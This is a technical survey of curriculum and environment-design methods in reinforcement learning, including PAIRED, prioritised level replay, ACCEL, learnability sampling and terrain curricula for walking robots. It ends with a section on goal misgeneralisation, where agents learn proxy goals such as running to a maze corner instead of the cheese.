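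To prove this, let C be the gap. On a solvable level, the policy in the last condition succeeds, so its regret is at most the spread of successful returns, which is less than C. On an unsolvable level every policy fails, so this policy's regret is at most the spread of failing returns, which is also less than C. Its largest regret is therefore less than C, and a minimax regret policy's largest regret can be no higher. Failing on a solvable level gives a regret of at least C, so a minimax regret policy never fails on a solvable level.

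The reward in the maze experiments doesn't meet the condition on spreads. Successful returns range from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the gap between the worst success and failure is only 0.1. Giving up on a distant goal with a best return of 0.3 produces a regret of 0.3, but taking 100 unnecessary steps on a short maze produces a regret of 0.36. A minimax regret policy might therefore give up on some distant goals to be faster elsewhere. With a reward of 1 − c × M/T, the condition holds whenever c is below 0.5. Any c above 0 still gives shorter mazes more regret at the start, so a designer can get both the guarantee and the easy start by using a smaller time penalty.

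A single policy may not be able to succeed in every level if the agent can't see which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at one end of the crossbar and no sign of which end. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end. An agent that guesses averages 0, while a policy that knew the answer would get 1, so the regret is 1 and training can't reduce it. If the other levels are ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, the T-mazes always have the most regret. A generator that maximises regret will keep choosing them even if the agent could still learn a great deal in the ordinary mazes. An agent that fails every ordinary maze would still satisfy minimax regret, because its largest regret would be 1 even if it solved them.

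### The equilibrium theorem

The main theorem about the PAIRED game concerns its Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The protagonist has a minimax regret policy at any equilibrium where the generator and the antagonist could not do better against it even by changing their strategies together. The proof treats these two as one player, since both maximize regret. The game then has two players with exactly opposed objectives, so the result follows from the minimax theorem, a standard theorem for such games.

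The generator and antagonist must be treated as a pair. If the generator builds only sealed mazes and neither agent can solve any maze, neither agent can improve its score by learning, because the goal is out of reach. The generator can't gain by building an easier maze, because both agents would still fail. This is a Nash equilibrium with two useless agents. It doesn't satisfy the theorem's extra condition, because the generator and antagonist could create regret by changing together, with one building a solvable maze and the other learning to solve it.

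Without that condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The two useless agents also meet this standard, so the guarantee is weak when the antagonist performs poorly.

Later papers state similar equilibrium results. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that, if the reward meets the conditions for success, an agent at equilibrium can solve every solvable level. *SPADE* (2026), which trains a reasoning agent on environments from a learned designer, reaches a stronger conclusion by also making a stronger assumption. If one policy is optimal in every environment, the agent has zero regret in all of them at any equilibrium where neither side randomises. Otherwise, the designer could increase its reward by switching to an environment where the agent still has regret.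 *SPADE* also points out that nothing stops an adversary that merely lowers the agent's return from choosing useless environments.

Training can come close to an equilibrium without reaching it, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) analyses this case as part of an argument about which goals agents learn. If the protagonist could reduce its expected regret by at most ε with a different policy, and the level generator could raise it by at most δ with different levels, then the protagonist's largest regret is within ε + δ of the lowest achievable. δ is hard to measure because that requires knowing how well the best policy would do on levels the generator hasn't tried.

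### Tests in mazes

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with a minimax adversary, made by removing PAIRED's antagonist. They trained each method five times with different random seeds, then ran every agent ten times on each test maze without further training. All the methods did well on an empty grid, and with 50 scattered blocks only the agents trained with the minimax adversary did noticeably worse. The differences between methods were larger on mazes designed by people to be difficult.

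| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED's agents solved Labyrinth in 20 of 50 runs and Maze in 9 of 50. The runs are not independent, because each of the five trained agents made ten of them. The 40 per cent success rate on Labyrinth could come from two agents that always solved it and three that never did. The agents hadn't seen these mazes before, but the researchers had chosen the training settings using a separate set that included another labyrinth, so they had prepared for mazes of roughly this kind.

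The comparison with the adversary is more informative because the main change was the antagonist. The zeros for randomisation are weaker evidence because randomisation outperformed PAIRED when Jiang and colleagues later allowed it 50 blocks.

Records of the training levels support the explanation of why PAIRED starts easy. Its mazes began with few blocks and short routes, then gained blocks and longer routes as the agents improved. The agents trained against an adversary could eventually solve mazes about as long as those solved by agents trained with randomisation. Using three adversaries and three agents in rotation made little difference.

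### A simulated hopping robot

The same paper tests a one-legged robot in a physics simulator. The generator twists the robot's joints at every time step as the robot tries to hop, instead of building a layout. The protagonist and antagonist face the same twists so that the comparison is fair. The robot first practised for 100 rounds without interference. Over the next 300 rounds, the researchers raised the generator's strength from a tenth of the robot's strength to all of it.

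Once the minimax adversary reached full strength, it could make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's generator also lowered the robot's reward but kept the task feasible, because the generator gets no reward for torques that defeat both agents. When the researchers changed the simulated masses and friction, the PAIRED policies were more robust than those trained against the minimax adversary.

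The gradual increase in the adversary's strength was a hand-made curriculum, and the adversary did its damage only after the limit on its strength was gone. An engineer who found the right limit might have got good results from the adversary too, so PAIRED's advantage here is that nobody had to find one. The test included physical changes of the kind that cause trouble on real robots, but the robot hopped only in simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure a simulation-to-reality gap.

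### Learning to fill in web forms

Jaques and Dennis acknowledge that the mazes were far simpler than most real tasks. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) tried a harder task. An agent fills in forms on websites, following an instruction that gives details such as the date and destination of a flight. The generator builds each website from a set of 40 ready-made elements. Of these, 26 require an entry that counts towards the task, such as a surname or a departure date, and 14 are mostly clutter, such as a footer or a menu. The agent earns partial reward for each correct entry, 1 or −1 at the end for success or failure, and a small penalty for every step.

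PAIRED in its original form failed to learn here. Gur and colleagues think one reason is that the two agents had very similar returns early on, so the regret was close to zero and told the generator little. They changed two things. First, they stopped fixing which agent was the antagonist, and calculated the regret as

max(R_A, R_P) − ½(R_A + R_P) = ½|R_A − R_P|

where R_A and R_P are the two agents' returns. This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever either agent is ahead. Second, they added a term that encourages the generator to use fewer elements while the better agent is failing and more once it succeeds.

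With both changes, the agents completed more than 80 per cent of the easiest test tasks. Jaques and Dennis report a success rate of 75 per cent on the web tests, four times that of the best rival curriculum, which added elements on a fixed schedule. Early on, that curriculum did better than the version of PAIRED with only the first change, but its performance then fell as the websites became too hard for its agents.

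The test websites covered logging in, entering an address, paying, booking a flight and shopping. The agents had never seen these sites, but the researchers built them from the same 40 elements that the generator used, so the tests show that the agents could handle new combinations of elements rather than new kinds of element. The 2022 paper by Gur and colleagues extends the method with a larger group of agents and a more explicit reward for matching difficulty to ability. It reports about 90 per cent success on its hardest tasks and good results on real websites.

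The maze and web experiments gave opposite results on whether the same agent should always be the antagonist. In the mazes, Dennis and colleagues also tried treating whichever agent did better as the antagonist, and their agents did worse than with a fixed one. They suggest this was because the generator and antagonist could no longer coordinate, which the equilibrium theorem requires them to do. On the web tasks, the version with a fixed antagonist failed. In practice, a regret estimate that gives the generator something to learn from early in training may matter more than one that fits the theorem.

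### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

None of these experiments shows that the networks reached an equilibrium, and there are good reasons to doubt that they did. With the warehouse arm, for example, training can cycle. If most levels have light bins, the arm learns the careful reach. Its regret is then higher with heavy bins, so the generator switches to those and the arm learns the quick reach. Light bins now have a regret of 0.8, so the generator switches back.

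The game has an equilibrium in which light bins make up 20 per cent of the levels, the arm uses the quick reach for a fifth of its attempts, and both reaches succeed 80 per cent of the time. But the players respond to each other's latest behaviour, and those responses need not lead to the equilibrium. An engineer who stopped training at an arbitrary moment could end up with either reach.

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) note in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the original analysis treats the game as a finite table of policies and payoffs, whereas training adjusts the weights of several neural networks in small steps. The regret is not a simple bowl-shaped function of those weights, and such steps have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues think PAIRED is unlikely to reach one.

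They propose replacing the generator with adjustable probabilities over a fixed list of levels, plus a bonus for spreading the probabilities out. They prove that this version converges, but only to a point where neither side can gain much by a small change, and that point may fall short of minimax regret over all policies. With some practical departures from the theory, the method beat earlier ones in two of three test environments.

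If PAIRED doesn't converge, the protagonist learns only to match the antagonist, as Gur and colleagues point out in both papers. The curriculum therefore stops when the antagonist stops improving. An engineer can't detect this from regret alone, because regret is close to zero both when the two agents solve everything and when they solve nothing. The engineer can distinguish these cases by the antagonist's returns, but can't tell from them whether a better agent could have solved the levels on which both agents fail.

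## Curricula that select, edit or widen environments, and results on real robots

PAIRED can also fail when its two agents differ, because it estimates regret as the gap between their scores, which may have little to do with how much the protagonist still has to learn. Suppose that on a gently curving racetrack the antagonist scores 0.9 and the protagonist 0.4, while on a circuit full of hairpins both score 0.3 and a good driver would score 0.9. The estimated regret is 0.5 on the easy track and 0 on the hard one, so the generator builds easy tracks.

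Jiang and colleagues saw something similar in CarRacing. The generator produced tracks that happened to favour the antagonist, and training on them led the protagonist to drive poorly even on simple tracks. Over time the generated tracks became less complex. On the copies of Formula One circuits, PAIRED's agents drove worse than agents trained on random tracks.

The generator is also slow to adapt because it is a neural network that changes in small steps, so its levels lag behind the agents' abilities. In the maze experiments, PAIRED eventually built complex mazes, but random search with a good rule for choosing among the mazes it produced reached the same complexity in a fraction of the training steps.

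### Keeping the best random levels

That random search is called prioritised level replay, or PLR. It draws random levels, scores each one by how much the agent might learn from it, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer to reuse later. Jiang and colleagues proposed a variant called robust PLR.

1. With a fixed probability the program draws a new random level. Otherwise it picks one from the buffer, favouring high scores and levels it has not revisited for a long time, whose scores may be out of date.
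2. On a new random level, the agent plays an episode but its policy does not change. The episode only supplies a score.
3. On a level from the buffer, the agent plays and the learning algorithm updates the policy.
4. In both cases the program recalculates the level's score and decides whether the level deserves a place in the buffer.

Ordinary PLR trains on the data from step 2, but this version discards it for a game-theoretic reason. Training on random levels pulls the policy towards a high average return, while training on high-regret levels pulls it towards minimax regret. Jiang and colleagues prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share q of the training happens on levels that maximise regret, then at an equilibrium the policy's largest regret is within 2(1 − q) of the lowest achievable. This margin is 0.1 when q is 0.95, but 1 when q is 0.5, which guarantees nothing because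 regret cannot exceed 1. Dropping the updates on random levels removes the margin. Like the theorem about PAIRED, this result assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and that the score is the true regret.

PLR has no antagonist to compare the agent with, so it has to estimate regret from the agent's own results. One estimate is the positive value loss. During training the agent keeps a running prediction V(oₜ) of the return it expects after observing oₜ. The surprise at step t is

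δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

which is positive when the step went better than the agent had predicted. The score adds up the later surprises from each step, counts the total only if it is positive, and averages over the T steps of the episode:

positive value loss = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 )

where λ, between 0 and 1, makes distant surprises count for less. The other estimate, called maximum Monte Carlo, compares the prediction with the highest return R_max that the agent has ever achieved on that level:

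maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) )

In the mazes, Jiang and colleagues trained each method ten times for 250 million steps. Robust PLR solved significantly more of the human-designed test mazes than ordinary PLR or domain randomisation after the same number of policy updates. This comparison favours Robust PLR somewhat, because it had played extra episodes to score levels. Its agents learned to approximately follow the right-hand wall, a strategy that works in many mazes.

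In CarRacing, robust PLR scored significantly higher than ordinary PLR on the 20 Formula One circuits after five million training steps, although it had learned from only half of its episodes and made half as many updates. It also beat the best previously published CarRacing agent, which had trained for more than 400 times as many steps. Adding a replay buffer to PAIRED improved it considerably, but it still did worse than domain randomisation.

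To explain why random search beats a trained generator, Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret may depend on only a few features of a level, so that random draws find high-regret levels quickly. The earlier arithmetic about walls is consistent with this. Of a million random mazes with 50 blocks, about 125 would contain a complete wall with one gap, and a program that gave them high scores could send the agent back to each one many times.

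The regret estimate may not fully explain PLR's success. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) tested a version of PLR that replays the tracks most unlike those the agent has already experienced, without using regret. On the same 20 circuits, this version beat robust PLR by a clear margin, and a version that used both novelty and regret did best.

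### Editing levels

Selecting among randomly generated levels can't produce a level that the generator never draws. Even a million random mazes, for example, would probably not include a central cross of walls with one gap in each arm. ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), a 2022 extension of PLR, therefore takes high-scoring levels from the buffer, makes small random changes to them, scores the results and keeps the best.

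Small edits can build up structures that independent draws almost never produce. Suppose a program changes one random cell of the 13-by-13 grid at a time and keeps only the edits that add to a particular cross. It would need about 600 edits on average to build the cross's 21 blocks from an empty grid. ACCEL has no target structure and keeps an edited level only if the level scores well, so it will build walls only if half-built walls already give the agent trouble.

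The size of an edit depends on the simulator. Rutherford and colleagues made 20 changes at a time in mazes and five in their robot-navigation task. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) describe terrain by eight numbers between 0 and 1, and each edit in their version of ACCEL shifts two of them by at most 0.1. Their version starts from nearly flat ground, so difficulty can build up through editing. They note that ACCEL outperformed robust PLR, PAIRED and domain randomisation in its original tests on BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged walker.

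ACCEL edits a level straight after sampling it, whether or not the agent has learned to solve it. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) move to a harder level only when the agent's average return on the current one passes a threshold. They treat the levels as a graph in which each arrow leads to a slightly harder level, for example the same maze with one more block. Their program follows many random paths through the graph at once and abandons a path if the agent takes too long to pass the threshold. It then uses regret scores to find the levels where the agent still has most to learn, and starts several new paths from them.

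In simulated mazes and on BipedalWalker, this method produced more robust agents than random levels, PLR or ACCEL. It needs a designer who can say which changes make a level harder, which is easy for blocks in a maze but much less obvious for a robot that must choose between climbing stairs slowly and crossing gravel fast.

### What the regret estimates select

PLR and ACCEL depend on how well their scores estimate regret, and both estimates use the agent's own predictions. For example, suppose a level lasts a single step and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p and predicts exactly p, a success exceeds the prediction by 1 − p, and a failure adds nothing to the positive value loss. The average score is therefore p(1 − p), which is the level's learnability.

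But an agent that sees only a small patch of the world may be unable to tell an easy level from a hard one. Suppose it predicts 0.7 on every level. Each success then beats the prediction by 0.3, so a level it solves with probability p has a positive value loss of 0.3p, and the levels it always solves score highest.

| Score | Never solved | Solved half the time | Always solved | Level with the highest score |
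|---|---|---|---|---|
| True regret, if every level is solvable | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Never solved |
| Positive value loss, accurate predictions | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | Solved half the time |
| Positive value loss, 0.7 predicted everywhere | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Always solved |
| Maximum Monte Carlo, accurate predictions | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Solved half the time |
| Maximum Monte Carlo, 0.7 predicted everywhere | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Tie between the last two |
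| Learnability | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | Solved half the time |

Robust PLR and ACCEL normally use one of the two estimates. With either one, they would choose the level that the agent sometimes solves if the predictions are accurate, but might return the agent to levels it has mastered if the predictions are poor. They would not choose the level with the highest true regret under either estimate, because the agent has never solved that level and so has no evidence that it can be solved.

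Rutherford and colleagues found that poor predictions are normal, at least in their robot-navigation task. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each level's scores with how often the agent solved it. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. The positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that solved levels often scored as high as instructive ones. The researchers think the underlying cause is that an agent with a limited view predicts its returns badly.

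Averaged over training, agents solved between 84 and 97 per cent of their attempts on levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers, and the mean learnability of those levels was 0.01 or 0.02 out of a possible 0.25. Agents learned about as little from the levels these methods selected as from random ones, although the figures for random levels come from different agents.

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether regret itself is a bad guide or only the estimates of it are. They gave a program information that no practical method would have, which was whether each level could be solved. The program then picked the solvable levels with the highest failure rate, 1 − p, which is close to true regret when only success counts. Agents trained this way did very well, but those trained when the program could also pick unsolvable levels did badly. The results support regret as a guide, though the test relied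 on knowing which levels were solvable.

### Training on levels that the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues' own method, sampling for learnability, measures p directly instead of using regret. By default, the program draws 5,000 random levels, runs the current policy on each for 2,000 steps and keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability, p(1 − p). For the next 50 policy updates, half of the training levels come from this list and half are new random draws. The program then makes a new list, because the old one is out of date once the agent has improved. The selected levels had a mean learnability of 0.22, and agents solved them 59 per cent of the time.

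This testing is fairly quick because a simulator can run thousands of levels in parallel and the learning algorithm doesn't run on them. Training in the robot-navigation task took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomisation and 84 for robust PLR. With four robots at once, it took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL.

In the navigation task, sampling for learnability was clearly more robust than the other practical methods on each agent's worst levels. In the mazes, most methods did about equally well on levels designed by people, and sampling for learnability did best on the worst random levels. Replacing PLR's maximum Monte Carlo score with learnability also improved PLR's results. Since only the score changed, this is good evidence that the original score had limited PLR's performance.

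The exact formula seems to matter less than excluding levels the agent always or never solves. In the navigation task, a score that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 did slightly better than one that peaked at 0.5, and one that peaked at 0.99 did poorly. A rule that treated all partly solved levels alike was worse than p(1 − p), but it still beat PLR and ACCEL.

The method needs tasks with a clear success or failure, and it assumes that chance does not affect the outcome. Like PLR, it depends on the random generator, so it has almost nothing to select if almost no random draws give valid levels. It also skips every level that the agent has never solved, including some that a better agent could solve, until practice on other levels brings them within reach.

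### Guarantees of convergence

Work since 2025 has tried to give these methods a firmer foundation. The convergence proof by Monette and colleagues requires the probabilities on their fixed list of levels to change much faster than the policy. It also covers only scores, such as regret, that make the agent and the adversary exact opponents. Learnability doesn't qualify, because an agent can raise its return and a level's learnability together, as it does when its success rate goes from 10 to 50 per cent.

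The version with the guarantee did not always work best. On XLand-Minigrid, a large family of grid tasks with changing rules, the method considerably outperformed earlier ones, but only when it used learnability. In mazes, where a program can calculate the true regret, the regret version was much more robust than any rival on the hardest solvable levels. The practical versions for both tasks replaced low-scoring levels with new ones during training, although the proof assumes a fixed list of levels. The guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

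Monette and colleagues also extended learnability to tasks with graded scores. They multiply the standard deviation of a level's returns by a weight that is largest when the level's mean return is close to the average for the whole list. A level where the agent scores erratically but usually very badly therefore gets low priority. With this score, both their own method and sampling for learnability beat the previous best result, set by PLR, on Craftax, a survival game with many subtasks.

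### Fourteen curricula on simulated walking robots

Most of these comparisons used mazes and other simple worlds, but Gilewicz and colleagues ran 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, with five training runs for each combination. Each level was a patch of ground with its own slope, stairs, gaps, blocks and roughness. An attempt succeeded if the robot covered a set distance without falling.

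The standard method in robotics for this task is a hand-designed terrain curriculum, in which the ground is arranged in rows of increasing difficulty. In this benchmark, a group of simulated robots moved up a row when at least half of them succeeded and down a row when they covered, on average, less than half the commanded distance. Groups that passed the top row moved to a random row, so that training still included easier ground. This method needs no regret estimate, buffer or second agent.

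The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for two of the robots. "Mild" levels are random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty. "New" terrain means structured courses, such as regular stairs or trenches, that no method trained on.

| Training method | Go1, mild | Go1, new | Barkour, mild | Barkour, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
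| Domain randomisation, easy levels only | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Domain randomisation, mixed difficulty | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Robust PLR with learnability as its score | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |

Uniform randomisation failed here because the levels were too hard, the opposite of its problem in the mazes. At full difficulty, no method solved more than 19.1 per cent of random levels on the Go1 or 5 per cent on the Barkour, so an agent trained only on such levels spent most of its time falling over. Shrinking the terrain nearly doubled success on the Go1's mild levels and nearly tripled it on the Barkour's. A researcher who had compared a curriculum only with the first row might have credited the curriculum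 with gains that easier terrain alone could produce.

On the Barkour, training only on easy ground matched the terrain curriculum on mild levels but trailed it by 14.5 percentage points on the new courses, where learnability scores did best. So adapting the training levels does seem to help, and tests on familiar random levels can miss the benefit.

Gilewicz and colleagues used four test sets per robot, for a total of 20 comparisons, and counted how often each method was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The terrain curriculum met this standard 13 times, ACCEL 11 times and PAIRED once. Robust PLR and full-range randomisation never met it. PAIRED also took nearly twice as long to run, because it simulates a second agent. With only five runs per method, meeting the standard is weak evidence that a method is as good as the best, and success on the Go1 and the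 Barkour was still rising when training stopped. Results also varied by robot. For example, a variant of PAIRED that makes its two agents imitate each other led every test on the simulated Spot but almost never succeeded on the Go2.

A terrain curriculum requires someone to arrange the ground by difficulty, which is hard to do with natural terrain. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) trains a model to predict how hard a route across a terrain map is for the current policy, and uses the predictions to choose the next routes. The paper reports a success rate 56.3 per cent higher than training without a curriculum, and 18.5 per cent higher than a handcrafted curriculum on the hardest terrain.

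### Widening the ranges: a robot hand and a Rubik's cube

Other methods adjust the range of randomisation during training. Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI developed for a robot hand, starts with a single, fixed simulated environment. It then widens a separate range for each parameter as the agent learns to handle the variation.

Suppose the range for friction has grown to between 0.4 and 0.6. In some episodes, the program sets friction to 0.6 and draws all the other parameters at random from their current ranges. It averages the agent's performance over a batch of these episodes. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves the limit out to, say, 0.65, and if it is below a lower threshold, the program moves the limit back in. It adjusts the lower limit and the ranges of all the other parameters in the same way, so engineers no longer have to guess the widest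 range the agent can handle.

The program tests one limit at a time, so its results provide little information about combinations. An arm might handle the lightest bin and the glossiest packaging separately, and the program would widen both ranges even if the arm failed whenever the two occurred together.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), a conventional algorithm determined which faces to turn, and the policy turned them with the fingers of one hand. A full solution took 43 successful manipulations, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds without completing the next manipulation. The best policy, which had trained for several months, averaged 26.8 successful manipulations over ten trials. It got far enough to solve a cube that needed 15 turns in six of the trials, and one that needed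 26 turns, about the hardest there are, in two.

Policies trained with manually set ranges failed to transfer to the real hand. In this direct comparison on hardware, the curriculum clearly outperformed plain randomisation. The comparison doesn't show how much of the final result came from the curriculum, since the best policy also had more training at a larger scale. With only ten trials, two successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 3 and 56 per cent.

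Active domain randomisation, which Mehta and colleagues proposed in the same year, keeps the ranges fixed and learns which values within them to use. It favours values that make the policy behave most differently from how it behaves in a reference simulation. This difference is easier to measure than regret, but a large difference need not indicate a weakness, because a policy can also behave differently when it has adapted well.

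Language models can also choose the ranges. *DrEureka* (2024) is a successor to Eureka, a system that uses a language model to search for reward functions. In DrEureka, the model also proposes which physical parameters to vary and how widely. These ranges stay fixed throughout training, so the method is domain randomisation with better-informed limits rather than a curriculum.

### Curricula on real walking robots

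More recent hardware tests come mainly from walking robots. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, on 600 tasks. Each task combined a type of terrain, its difficulty, a forward speed and a turning speed. Nobody could put these in order of difficulty by hand, so the program measured learning progress, the change in a task's average reward since the previous check:

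LP(task) = average reward now − average reward at the previous check

The method samples each task with a probability proportional to exp(LP/β), so tasks with greater learning progress (LP) come up more often. A smaller β concentrates training on the fastest-improving tasks. Tasks that the robot always fails or has already mastered show no progress. In simulation, the method succeeded on 80 per cent of the tasks within 1,500 training rounds. Most of its rivals, including uniform sampling and PLR, did not reach that level in 3,000.

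The real robot then reached 2.5 metres per second on stairs, slopes and gravel, which the researchers believe is a record for this machine on rough ground. This shows that a policy trained with this curriculum can transfer. But Li and colleagues ran only their own policy on the robot, so the trial can't show that one trained on uniform draws would have done worse.

Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, tested competing policies on hardware. Their company, ANYbotics, makes the ANYmal robots and wanted to keep the robots' shanks (lower legs) from hitting steps. A robot can reach the top of a staircase despite such collisions, so a curriculum based only on success gives it little practice in avoiding them.

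The method trains a second network to predict a safety cost, which counts excessive tilting, legs folded too close to the body, and thigh or shank contact. At each moment of an episode, the network predicts 32 possible levels of future cost, and the program averages the two highest. Terrain and commands with high averages then appear more often in training. The program also replays random disturbances and physical settings from risky episodes. The method changes only these training conditions and leaves the reward the same.

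The researchers compared three training methods on an ANYmal D, with three separately trained policies for each method. Every policy crossed a 25-centimetre step 100 times, giving 300 crossings per method. People counted the contacts from recordings.

| Training method | Crossings with a shank collision, per 100 | Foot scuffs, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terrain curriculum | 25.7 | 31.0 |
| Learning progress | 29.0 | 14.3 |
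| Predicted safety cost | 10.7 | 29.0 |

The safety curriculum had the fewest shank collisions in all three sets of policies, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But foot scuffing was twice as common as with the learning-progress curriculum. Ovinnikov and colleagues had left foot contact out of the safety cost, and they suggest that their method moved contact from the shank to the foot.

In a staircase test with a different model of robot, the policy trained on predicted cost completed all 50 trips up and down without a shank collision. The policy from the standard curriculum completed 49 of 50 at practically the same speed, but hit its shank in 33 of them. In simulated stair climbing, the methods' average success rates had differed by less than two percentage points. Anyone who measured only completion would have concluded that the choice of curriculum hardly mattered.

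The baseline in these trials already adjusted the terrain to the robot's ability, so the trials compare one curriculum with another, whereas the Rubik's cube experiment compared a curriculum with plain randomisation. Ovinnikov and colleagues also compared their safety curriculum with a form of PLR, but only in simulation. In one of the harder terrain settings, PLR failed on 7.7 per cent of episodes and the safety curriculum on 4.8 per cent. That form of PLR scored levels by the size of the agent's prediction errors, without estimating regret.

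There is even less evidence from hardware for regret-based curricula. Jiang and colleagues tested robust PLR in simulated mazes and on simulated racetracks, and the benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues used no physical robots. Rutherford and colleagues expect policies from their navigation simulator to transfer because another team had moved a navigation policy from an equally detailed simulator to real robots. That is a reason to think the simulator is adequate for transfer, but it doesn't show whether the levels a curriculum picks in simulation are the ones a real robot needs to practise.

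## When rare situations decide which goal is learned

An agent that has rarely practised on some kind of level may lack the skill to handle it. It may also have the skill but pursue the wrong goal, because training rarely distinguished that goal from the intended one. Suppose a simulated mouse is trained to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner then earns almost the same return as going to the cheese. If the mouse learns to go to the corner, it will run there just as efficiently when the cheese is somewhere else.

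### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent played CoinRun, a game in which it starts at the left of a level and earns reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

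An average score can hide this by looking like partial success. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of 50,000 test levels, compared with about 55.5 per cent for a program that chose at random between three ways of moving right. The small difference may only reflect the agent's ability to avoid monsters and lava.

Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it competently and was penalised repeatedly. It did worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

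But "the wrong goal" is often a simplification. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always within a small region in one corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between a route to the cheese and a route to the corner, and it reached the cheese in roughly 71 per cent of them. Three distances, including the one between the mouse and the cheese at the point of choice, predicted the outcome 82 per cent of the time. The network also represented the cheese's location internally, and changing one of the 32,768 values at one stage of its processing could often send the mouse to a different place. The network had apparently learned both goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

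### Levels that tell two goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, formalizes the problem by comparing a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the highest possible return on the true goal.

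In the paper's maze, the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, the discount factor is 0.999, and an episode ends after 128 steps. Even a mouse that needed all 128 steps to reach the cheese would earn a discounted reward of 0.88, while a mouse that waits in the corner earns 0. So every maze where the mouse can reach the cheese and the cheese is not in the corner is C-distinguishing for C = 0.8.

Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, and assume all other levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. This can happen even if the simulator has the physics and the reward exactly right, because the only fault is that training includes too few C-distinguishing levels.

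The last ingredient is a tolerance, ε. Training stops after a finite time, so it finds a nearly optimal policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that this policy is within ε of the optimum on whatever objective training uses.

### Why a high average return permits the wrong goal

The first theorem concerns training for the highest average return, as in domain randomisation. If all returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

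The proof constructs such a policy. The policy does whatever is best for the proxy goal on every level. On each C-distinguishing level, where several behaviours may be equally good for the proxy goal, it picks one that loses more than C in true return. In training, it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels, because the best behaviour for the proxy goal there is also best for the true goal. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and at most α on average across training, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

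Suppose 0.5 per cent of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, so α = 0.005. Let the tolerance be 0.01, C be 0.8, and every deployment maze be distinguishing, so β = 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 in training and more than 0.8 in deployment.

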